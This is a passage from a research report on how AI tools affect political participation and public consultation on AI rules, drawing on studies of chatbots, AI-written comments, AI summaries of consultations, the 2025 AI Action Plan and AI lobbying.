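| Summarising, translating or extracting from documents | 11.8% |
| Expressing an opinion or arguing | 9.4% |
| Mobilising people, party organising, or help with an agency or legal matter | Just over 1% |

People thus use AI mainly to understand politics and much less to act on it. But the last row does not measure how often they contact officials, because a letter to a senator could count as writing. The classification is also rough, since the AI model that sorted the messages agreed with human readers about a message's purpose only 64 percent of the time. And the conversations come from people who used particular services or chose to share their chats, so they do not represent the population.

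### What voters learn from a chatbot

A chatbot could also strengthen political voice by helping people understand what is at stake. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested this with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Each voter answered questions about a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. A random half could consult a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide, and the other half had the guide itself.

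Voters with the chatbot did 18 percent better on questions that required reading further into the guide, and answered them about 10 percent faster. They did no better on basic questions. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, which matters for people who plan to argue with an official.

The chatbot also seemed to make people more curious. When they could look into an aspect of the measure that they had called important, those with the chatbot spent 80 percent longer on it. They were also 73 percent more likely to explore other measures on the ballot. This is some evidence that AI can increase motivation, at least among people who have already begun to read about a subject.

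But the gain in knowledge did not last. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz taken without the guide or the chatbot, and their written reasons for how they planned to vote were equally good. The chatbot also had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

Ash and colleagues found one sign of a levelling effect. In a bidding exercise that measured how burdensome people found it to seek more information, the chatbot reduced the burden for those who had known little about the measure. It did so only when the researchers had told them how well they had done with the chatbot. The result provides limited evidence about class because 80 percent of participants were highly educated.

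Other experiments suggest that people learn little more about politics from chatbots than from searching the internet. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent, though chatbot users took 6 to 10 percent less time. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

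The benefit may be greater for people who find official material hard to read. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025), 331 Germans discussed the 2024 European election with a chatbot. Participants with less education were more likely to say they felt informed afterwards. However, the study had no comparison group, and how informed participants felt may differ from how much they learned. Participants were also unusually engaged, since 88 percent had used Germany's main online voting guide, compared with an estimated 37 percent of eligible voters.

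Chatbots may give worse answers outside controlled studies. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Such mistakes do most harm to people with no other source to check them against.

### Letters to legislators

For people who do write to officials, the main question is whether a letter written by AI gets the same attention as any other. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how, in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. Undergraduate research assistants wrote some, and GPT-3 wrote the others after training on the students' letters. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on gun control, reproductive rights,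 education, health care, policing and taxes.

Legislators replied to emails written by GPT-3 only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates did not clearly differ on guns, health or education, but were about 4 points lower for the AI-written emails on the other three subjects. Some of the AI-written emails contained obvious mistakes, such as a "single father" named Rebecca. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so a current one would probably do at least as well.

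Kreps and Kriner were mainly worried about fake constituents, but their result also matters for real ones. Legislators replied to letters by GPT-3 almost as often as to letters by university students, who write better than most people. GPT-3 would therefore not have helped a good writer get more replies, but it might have helped a poor writer a lot. The experiment did not test this, because it included no letters by poor writers. It also measured only whether legislators replied, and a legislator can reply politely without changing their vote.

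Legislators' attitudes may have changed since most people learned about chatbots. In an experiment with emails from an imaginary sender, Zhu and Molnar found that people judged the sender much more harshly if they knew that AI had written the message. When they were not told whether AI was used, they judged the sender about as they would for a human-written message. When the researchers merely raised the possibility of AI, the ratings fell slightly. A legislator's staff who suspect AI in every letter might therefore give all letters a little less weight, which would also hurt people who write their own.

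Constituents might react too, perhaps by deciding a letter is no longer worth sending. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study how awareness of AI-written messages affects political attitudes and behaviour.

### From private complaints to public rules

The CFPB study is the best evidence that AI helps ordinary people deal with powerful institutions, but complaints differ from political participation in who benefits. Someone who wins a refund keeps it, while a letter that helps bring about a better rule on AI benefits everyone affected, including people who did nothing. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, a problem known as free-riding, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

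Two examples with invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a bank customer seeks a $200 refund. If AI raises the chance of success from 40 to 47 percent, it is worth an average of $14 to the customer, as well as saving time. Suppose also that stricter limits on a data centre's generators would be worth $200 to each nearby resident, and that one more letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing them. The letter is worth an average of 2 cents to the resident who writes it. AI might cut the time needed to write it from three hours to half an hour, but that is still a lot of time to spend for 2 cents.

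If looser limits would save the company $20 million, however, a comment with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of success is worth $2,000 to it. The company would not pay $5,000 to prepare that comment, but it would pay $1,000 if AI cut the cost that far. Cheaper writing could therefore lead more organisations with large stakes to comment without changing whether most individuals do.

People do take part in politics, even when by this sort of calculation they shouldn't. They write because they are angry, feel a duty or enjoy being involved, and someone with a fact that the agency lacks can have a much higher chance of success than 1 in 10,000. Someone willing to spend half an hour but not three hours might write only because AI is available. AI should therefore draw in people with a moderate interest in an issue. Interest in politics tends to rise with education, so these new participants could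 well be better educated than those who still stay out.

The incentive to free-ride also varies between AI rules. The woman who lives beside the data centre has less reason to leave the work to others, because she breathes the smoke herself and has few neighbours to rely on. A rule that makes developers report safety incidents might benefit hundreds of millions of people, but each so slightly that hardly any of them has a personal reason to spend an evening on it.

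### When AI does the asking

According to the civic voluntarism model, people often take part in politics because someone asks them, which suggests one way to address the problem. A chatbot that waits for questions cannot recruit people this way, but a campaign can use a chatbot to contact people and encourage them to act.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. Participants talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. With some, the model argued for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. With others, it discussed something neutral. All participants could then sign the petition on a separate website with their real name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the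 first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations got people to sign mainly if they already supported the cause. Giving people more information changed their opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Helping them plan how to act, for example, worked better. This fits Verba and colleagues' view that lack of knowledge is only one reason people stay out of politics.

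These results weaken the claim that AI cannot motivate people. But the researchers paid participants, and they note that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations without payment. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than writing a comment on a technical rule.

Whether recruitment by AI would narrow the class gap depends on whom campaigns approach. In later work, Brady, Schlozman and Verba found that people who recruit others for political activity look for those most likely to say yes, who tend to be better educated and better off. AI makes each request cheaper, so campaigns could approach people they now pass over, but they could also contact the same supporters more often.

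### The class gap in participation

No study described here measures whether AI widens or narrows the gap in political participation between social classes. Shin and colleagues come closest to testing its effect on a real outcome, but their data cannot show whether AI led new people to complain or only helped those who would have complained anyway. The surveys of political AI use do not break down results by income or education, and the voting experiment in California found no clear effect on turnout for anyone.

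A proper test would give AI tools to a random selection of people at all levels of education and count the letters, comments and votes of everyone in the study over several months. Recruiting them would be difficult, because people who volunteer for research on politics tend to be politically active already. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested an AI tool called VoicesView with 72 residents of Seattle and Ann Arbor, whom the researchers describe as civically engaged. Seventy-two percent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and most used chatbots several times a week.

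## Who is heard when governments consult on AI

AI may help people write to officials, but their letters affect policy only if officials act on them. Public consultations offer some of the best evidence on whether officials do, because governments often publish both the comments and the decision that followed. Businesses have clear advantages in these consultations, though researchers disagree about how much those advantages affect the outcome.

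### Proposed rules and requests for information

US agencies consult the public in two main ways. In notice-and-comment, the agency has already drafted a rule, and it must answer the significant comments when it issues the final version. If it ignores a serious argument, a court can strike the rule down. In a request for information, the agency asks for advice before it has a draft. It doesn't have to reply to the people who respond, and the result may be a nonbinding report or strategy.

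Influence is also easier to measure in notice-and-comment rulemaking, because a researcher can compare the draft rule with the final one. A request for information leaves only the finished document. A proposal in it may have come from the comments, or the government may have intended it all along.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and to produce an action plan within 180 days. A request for information ran from 6 February to 15 March and drew 10,068 comments. The White House said it was seeking views from interested parties, including academia, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments. Individuals sent more than nine-tenths of the comments, although the White House's list did not mention them.

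The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 comments from organisations and over 9,000 from individuals. Nearly all the individuals raised the risk that AI companies infringe copyright when they train their models. The plan, published on 23 July, did not mention copyright.

For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used an AI model to sort all 10,068. They finished in June, before the government published the plan. Technology companies broadly wanted American leadership, more energy and computing power, and light regulation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms asked for federal rules that would override state laws on AI.

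The companies disagreed about much else. Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards that would build public trust. Meta opposed export controls on models that anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and compulsory tests for national-security risks.

Advocacy groups wanted enforceable protections. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular audits of AI systems for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted the public to be able to comment before agencies adopt AI tools.

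| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and worker training | Many organisations, including Amazon, Google and Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| More data centres and energy | Many organisations, especially large technology companies | Yes, with faster permits and weaker environmental rules |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms | In part: agencies may limit funding to states whose AI rules get in the way |
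| Guardrails on high-risk uses of AI | Many organisations | No, apart from some work by the federal standards agency |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | No |
| Protection of copyright | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | No |
| Action against "woke AI" | A few organisations | Yes, as a top priority |

The largest group of commenters got nothing on copyright, the subject it cared about most. Organisations also asked in large numbers for privacy law and guardrails and got neither, so the outcome was not clearly a victory for industry over the public. The plan avoided proposing legislation, which could explain its silence on both copyright and privacy. Some of what organisations did get was already administration policy, such as the goal of American dominance in AI, which Trump had set before anyone commented.

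Whether the limits on state regulation appear to reflect public comments depends on whose comments one reads. The IAPP looked for themes across the 755 organisations' comments and classed the limits as the administration's own idea. Carvão and colleagues found requests for federal override of state laws throughout the submissions of leading developers and their investors. A few very large companies would hardly affect a count of common themes, even if officials listened to them more than to anyone else.

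The plan's silence on copyright also favored AI developers, who could keep training on copyrighted work while courts decided whether the law's "fair use" exception covers it. Artists who wanted the government to stop the practice had to wait. Trump argued against strict enforcement of copyright in the speech that launched the plan. Still, this case doesn't show who influenced the plan, because nobody knows what it would have said without the comments.

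### What commenters tell regulators

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies could dominate a procedure that is open to everyone. In what she called information capture, companies gain control over a regulator by supplying most of the technical information it relies on. An agency that has to work through thousands of pages from companies may end up discussing a proposed rule on their terms.

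Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal consultations on AI, including proposed rules and requests for information. They used an AI model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments. In comments of equal length, business cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. If information capture worked through comments, business should have supplied the most evidence.

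By their estimates, a business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources. Trade associations cited about 7, civil society groups about 9, universities nearly 10, and individuals only 2 or 3. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, perhaps because firms leave legal argument to their associations.

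These comparisons leave out the advantage of being able to write more. In the same model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its number of citations by about 2.4, so a company that writes twice as much as a civil society group cites about as many sources in total.

Citations also don't capture the information that companies are best placed to supply. If the company that owns the data centre sends the agency its engine logs and cost records, it cites nobody, and outsiders have no published source to check the figures against. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture, and they add that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

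Tran and colleagues narrowed 13,698 comments to the 2,664 they analysed. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. They also removed form letters, such as two nearly identical ones on copyright, one from an animator and the other from a small-business owner. The finding about business probably holds despite these exclusions because it compares organisations with each other, but the data leave out the typical comment from an individual.

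Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) came to a different view of information capture in *DOCKET*, using a much larger collection of 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies on all subjects between 2016 and 2026. Economic costs were the main concern in 63 percent of industry comments, and legal questions in 67 percent of those from law firms. Agencies can hardly ignore either subject, because presidents require them to weigh costs and benefits and courts can overturn unlawful rules. Individuals' concerns included the environment (35 percent), health (20 percent) and fairness (12 percent). Spangher and colleagues see this as confirmation of Wagner's theory.

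The two findings are compatible, since a comment can address the questions regulators must answer and still cite few sources. But the theory's central claim is that agencies come to depend on what business tells them, and neither study measured this.

### Whose comments change the rules

Research on whether comments change rules has also produced mixed results. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) later found that only business comments influenced the content of final rules, according to Fan and Yao's summary in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026).

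Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests caution in treating an agency's reference to a comment as a sign of influence. In the 854 federal rules it examined from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court. When an agency discusses a company's comment at length, it may therefore be explaining why it rejected the comment.

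Agencies sometimes adopt commenters' wording. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to clauses that agencies had changed or added in the final rule. Agencies had taken wording directly from 11 percent of the comments matched to changed clauses and 26 percent of those matched to new ones. Human reviewers confirmed four in five of the cases they checked. The 11 and 26 percent figures exclude comments on clauses that stayed the same, so the rate for all comments would be much lower.

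Fan and Yao studied responsiveness to comments on individual clauses, such as emission limits, deadlines and exemptions. They used AI to divide 36 environmental rules from 2010 to 2022 into clauses and to match 70,075 comments to them. This worked for 29 of the rules. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the 12,243 clauses in the drafts of those rules, or 5.6 percent.

The EPA revised 69 percent of the clauses on which at least five people had commented, and 51.5 percent of the rest. But some rules attract more comments and also change more for other reasons. Among clauses in the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for those with at least five commenters, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.9, so comments could have had no effect or a considerable one. Most revisions were to clauses that no one had commented on, so much of the change must have had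 other causes.

EPA also showed no clear sign of treating organisations and individuals differently within the same rule. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, in who can find the clauses that matter, understand them and contest them before the deadline. Skill and staff would therefore matter even if officials were fair.

The conclusion is plausible, but Fan and Yao inferred it from which rules and clauses people comment on, and did not test anyone's ability to read a rule. They also had to guess from the titles of comments which ones came from organisations. Their data lack many of the longer submissions, because more than half of all comments to the EPA in this period came only as attachments, and they recovered the text of just 1,634 of these. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, kept long attachments and left out short comments.

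### Help with finding the clause

If Fan and Yao are right, an AI tool could help laypeople more by showing them what a proposal would require than by improving their prose. Spangher and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They gave five AI models, including GPT-5, the text of proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what people had told the agency. The test covered 558 consultations on proposals of moderate length.

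The models, tested with and without extra help, commented on 78 to 99 percent of the clauses in a proposal, while human commenters as a group addressed 46 percent. A resident who asks a chatbot about the generator proposal will therefore probably find the relevant clause somewhere in its answer. But most models were hardly better than chance at picking out the clauses that people had cared about, so she would still have to work out for herself which clause would put more smoke on her street.

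The models' comments also differed in content from what people wrote. The differences below are for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change to the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

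Spangher and colleagues checked whether models' claims took the same side as real commenters' claims on the same matter. For four of the five models, agreement was lowest with labour unions. GPT-5's claims matched the unions' position 61 percent of the time and industry's 68 percent, and the gap was much wider for some older models. Telling the GPT models to write as a union changed this by only a few percentage points.

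This may make AI look less useful to ordinary people than it is, because the models had no commenter to tell them what had happened on a particular street. Someone who gives a chatbot her own notes supplies the experience that its drafts otherwise lack. The risk is greater for people who ask for a complete comment and send whatever they get, because it will probably be moderate and procedural and contain little that the agency did not already know.

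In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with help from an AI model. Participants who had help found the task easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher, whatever their level of education. But these participants did not report understanding the policy any better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

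AI did not benefit any educational group more than the others, so it neither narrowed nor widened the gap in comment quality. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the gain could still matter more to less educated people, because it may lift their comments to the level that officials take seriously. Suppose officials give real attention only to comments that score at least 6 out of 10. If AI raises one person's comment from 5 to 7 and another's from 7 to 9, only the first person gets a hearing they would not otherwise have had. Whether officials apply such a threshold is unknown, and any threshold could rise once most comments are well written.

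### Mass-produced opposition

AI also makes it easier to fake public support, and a dispute in Southern California shows how hard it can be to tell whether that has happened. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for over 17 million people, considered rules to move households from gas heaters to electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items before it attract fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

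The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but he did not say who had paid for the campaign. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, brought the case to wide attention in 2026.

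Both claims in that headline are uncertain. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reported for the news site Canary Media that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied that the company used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. An environmental campaigner told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial, and advocates asked state and local prosecutors to investigate.

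There is some evidence that people's names appeared on emails they had not sent. District staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two said they had written the emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address under different names, and an email that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing his own agency's rule.

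But the campaign could have produced many genuine emails. CiviClick said it had contacted over half a million people, so a 4 percent response rate would have been enough to generate 20,000 messages.

It is just as hard to show that the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it. Klink said they had made a massive difference, but the claim appeared in a sponsored article and Klink had a commercial reason to make it. The board had also heard from almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have mattered.

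Mass campaigns seem to have less effect on federal agencies. Tran and colleagues cite research that found mass comments had little measurable influence on final federal rules, which fits EPA's advice that commenting is not a vote. On a board of elected and appointed members, however, some members may reasonably want to know how many residents object. Mass comments that are easy to produce may therefore distort local and legislative decisions more than they distort technical federal rules.

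*Public Pressure*, a study of comment campaigns at federal agencies, found that public interest organisations, rather than businesses, mobilised most mass comments, and that just 100 organisations were behind more than 80 percent of all public comments. Public interest groups have members who will sign a letter. AI could be most valuable to interests that have money but few supporters, because it can turn one client's position into thousands of messages that look independent.

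Officials elsewhere have faced similar problems. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders said they had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that had come through another campaign platform and opposed air-quality rules. None of these cases establishes that AI wrote the messages.

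Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a California bill, introduced in February 2026, that would allow public agencies to ignore feedback generated by AI. If officials applied this to any text drafted by a chatbot, they would also exclude residents who used one to organize their own observations. It is better to check who sent a comment than how they wrote it. But people may stay silent if they have to give personal information, while this requirement will not deter a company with a legal department.

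### When AI reads the comments

Agencies have begun to use AI to cope with the volume of comments. At least seven US federal agencies report using it to help analyse them, according to Spangher and colleagues. If officials read a summary instead of the comments, they may never see what the summary leaves out.

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether a commenter's identity affects how AI models summarise the comment. They took 182 real comments on two environmental proposals and removed personal details. To each comment they then added a name that suggested a man or woman from one of four racial groups, and an occupation, either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight AI models summarised these versions and others that contained added errors, producing more than 106,000 summaries.

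Only occupation made a consistent difference. When the same comment appeared to come from a street vendor, the summary preserved less of its meaning and used simpler language. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent. The difference was small, at about 1 percent in similarity of meaning and 0.7 of a school grade in reading level. It appeared larger for poorly written comments, though this result was exploratory. A bias of this size would rarely hide an argument, but it could affect every comment an agency processes.

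Spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference to the summaries, while better arguments and clearer organisation were associated with more faithful ones. A commenter who uses AI only to correct mistakes may therefore gain little if another AI model summarises the comment, and would benefit more from help with the argument itself.

A summary of many comments has to leave most of them out, so it can more easily be unfair. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time and asked participants whether they held a minority view. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

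In 2025, the Canadian government asked the public about a national AI strategy. It received over 64,600 answers from 11,383 people and processed them with several language models and human review. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the official summaries of two topics, education and trust, with about 5,250 responses in English. A program measured how close each response was in meaning to the nearest of the six sentences in the summary.

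Mahajan reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9 percent of participants on education and 15.3 percent on trust. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16 percent of scores in any bell-shaped distribution are that low, so a much better summary could have produced nearly the same percentages.

The share of responses with low scores differed sharply between groups. On trust, 88 percent of responses in a group expressing distrust of technology and oversight scored below the program's threshold, compared with none in a group about building public trust in AI. On education, 79 percent of responses from critics of educational technology fell below it, compared with none from people who wrote about workforce skills. Short answers also scored lower than long ones on both topics.

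The pattern had exceptions. Under 1 percent of a group labelled as sceptical of AI in education fell below the threshold, and the summary on trust included a sentence about strong scepticism. A blunt rejection of AI may also score low partly because its wording is unlike that of official documents, even those that report opposition fairly. Mahajan did not compare the summaries with any written without AI, and civil servants might have left out the same critics.

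The consequences of a poor summary depend on the type of consultation. If an agency overlooks a significant argument in notice-and-comment rulemaking, an affected party may be able to challenge the rule in court. Companies and large advocacy groups can afford to sue far more easily than a street vendor can. In a request for information like the one for the AI Action Plan, commenters generally have no such remedy, and a person whose view the summary omits may never find out.

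## Whether the advantaged want different AI rules, and whether they get them

Greater influence changes a decision only when the people who have it want something different from everyone else. How much the decision changes depends on how far apart their preferences are.

The ratio of influence, R, allows a rough calculation. Suppose that groups H and L are the same size, that shares sH and sL of their members support a rule, and that officials weight each person's view by that person's influence. The support that officials perceive is then

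perceived support = (R × sH + sL) / (R + 1)

If 60 percent of each group supports the rule, perceived support is 60 percent whatever the influence ratio R is. If instead 50 percent of H and 70 percent of L support it, perceived support is 60 percent when everyone has equal influence, 56.7 percent at the starting ratio of 2, and 55.9 percent at 2.41, the ratio in the amplifying case. The inequality that existed before AI lowers perceived support by 3.3 points, and AI lowers it by another 0.8. With these invented ratios, AI's effect is always about 4 percent of the gap in support between the groups, so it could change the outcome of a close decision but would rarely reverse a clear one.

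### Whether policy follows affluent Americans

In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions about proposed changes in US federal policy and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. When richer and poorer people disagreed, policy followed what richer people wanted and had almost no relation to what poorer people wanted.

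*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) extended this work. For 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change. The table shows how strongly adoption was related to the preferences of each of these three groups, first alone and then with the other two in the same model.

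| Whose preferences | Estimated effect, alone | Estimated effect, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| People with middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On its own, the first row suggests that average citizens have considerable influence, but almost all of it disappears once the model includes the affluent and the interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did.

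Critics replied that affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences in these data was 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, found that the method tends to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In the same data, when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their preferred outcome about as often as the affluent did. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of middle-income and rich people were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. The rich won 53 percent of the other 185, a split that could easily be due to chance.

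In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns (2015) argued more broadly that the proposals affluent people liked most tended to be the ones average citizens liked most, even where the two groups' levels of support differed. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore produce much the same policies as one that listened to average citizens. Gilens called this democracy by coincidence, since people who get what they want only while richer people agree with them have no protection if that agreement ends.

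The critics' point applies less to the finding on interest groups, because the groups' positions were almost uncorrelated with what average citizens wanted. Gilens and Page estimated separate effects of 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups, such as unions. However, their full model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in policy outcomes.

### Opinion on AI by income, education and use

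If Enns is right about AI, rich and poor people should have similar views of it. The survey by Gottfried and colleagues asked people what effect they expected AI to have on themselves and on society over the next 20 years. Some respondents expected equal good and harm or were unsure.

| Family income | Good for me | Bad for me | Good for society | Bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 17% | 32% | 14% | 40% |
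| Middle | 22% | 32% | 16% | 42% |
| Upper | 34% | 24% | 23% | 33% |

Upper-income people are the only income group in which more expect AI to benefit them than to harm them. But even they are more likely to think it will harm society than help it. The share who expect harm to society differs by 7 points between upper-income and lower-income people. If support for a rule differed by that much, the amplifying case would move perceived support by about 0.3 points.

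Using AI does not seem to make people approve of it. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, but 48 percent of them expect AI to harm society and only 14 percent expect it to help. People who have heard a lot about AI are about as likely to expect it to harm society (39 percent) as those who have heard a little (41 percent).

Two-thirds of Americans also have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Confidence in the government seems to depend partly on who is in office. Since 2024, the share lacking it has risen 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats and fallen from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. Confidence in the government is also a poor guide to what rules people want, because someone who doubts its competence might want stricter rules or none at all.

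*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a 2024 Pew survey that compared the public with people who work on AI or study it. Of these experts, 56 percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Despite this gap, similar majorities of the experts (56 percent) and the public (58 percent) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

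Education may give people a reason to want protection from AI. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, Ford and Ford (2026) analysed the Census Bureau's June 2025 survey and found that 24 percent of AI users worried about AI's effect on their careers. The worry was concentrated among more educated users and those who worked from home, while income explained little of it. Only AI users answered this question, so the result does not show whether educated people worry more among the whole population.

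No poll cited here breaks down support for specific AI rules by income or education, and people in different groups may disagree more about specific rules than about regulation in general. A well-paid professional and the woman who lives beside the data centre might both tell a pollster that they want more regulation. But she has to breathe the smoke from the generators, while the professional may care more about keeping AI services cheap and reliable.

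### Users, employees and owners

The affluent person in Gilens and Page's study is at the 90th percentile of household income, which was about $146,000 in 2012. That is closer to the pay of an established lawyer or engineer than to a technology billionaire's income. Such a person may use AI every day and also fear losing work to it. Founders of AI firms and their investors have a different interest, because a rule that delays a product or requires expensive tests reduces their profits.

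Employees of AI firms depend on those firms for their pay and often own shares in them, but they also see the products up close. Even if they expect faster progress in AI than the public does, that would not show which rules they want, because a person who expects very powerful AI soon could see that as a reason to hurry or to regulate.

Political donations provide some evidence that employees and owners can want different things. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the state's law on the largest AI developers, ran for Congress in 2026. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against him. But OpenAI employees had made 21 contributions to Bores, worth $57,500, according to an early June version of the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. The tracker also listed 56 contributions worth $186,000 from Anthropic employees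 and 30 worth $73,800 from Google employees. These donors are a tiny share of the companies' staff, so the records show that some employees disagreed with their employers' leaders, but not what most employees thought.

### What the lobbying figures measure

AI firms can influence policy through their wealth, however well their staff use AI tools. Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned a record $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, 38 percent more than in the same quarter of 2024.

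That total both overcounts and undercounts spending on AI lobbying. Lobbyists do not have to divide their fees by subject, so a contract that covers taxes, trade and AI may count in full. The search also included terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses". But it left out companies' own filings, which cover their in-house lobbyists, and nobody has to disclose payments to unregistered advisers and public relations firms.

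In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent, reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, up from 11 percent in 2022. One mention in a year was enough to count, so many of these lobbyists probably spent little time on AI. The number who mentioned data centres grew from 68 to 406 over the same three years.

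Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of the 6,110 pairings, 5,016 involved corporations or their trade groups, and 1,094 involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who reported working on AI, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

Lobbyists' corporate clients do not all want the same AI rules. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government found that a society of composers and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Both groups have an interest in strong copyright, which thousands of individuals raised without success in their comments on the AI Action Plan. The recording association's chairman says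 that the administration's position on its issues changed a great deal between May and December 2025. He has an obvious reason to present his group's lobbying as effective, but if he is right, paid lobbyists may have achieved something that thousands of comments did not.

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives figures for individual companies in the second quarter of 2026.

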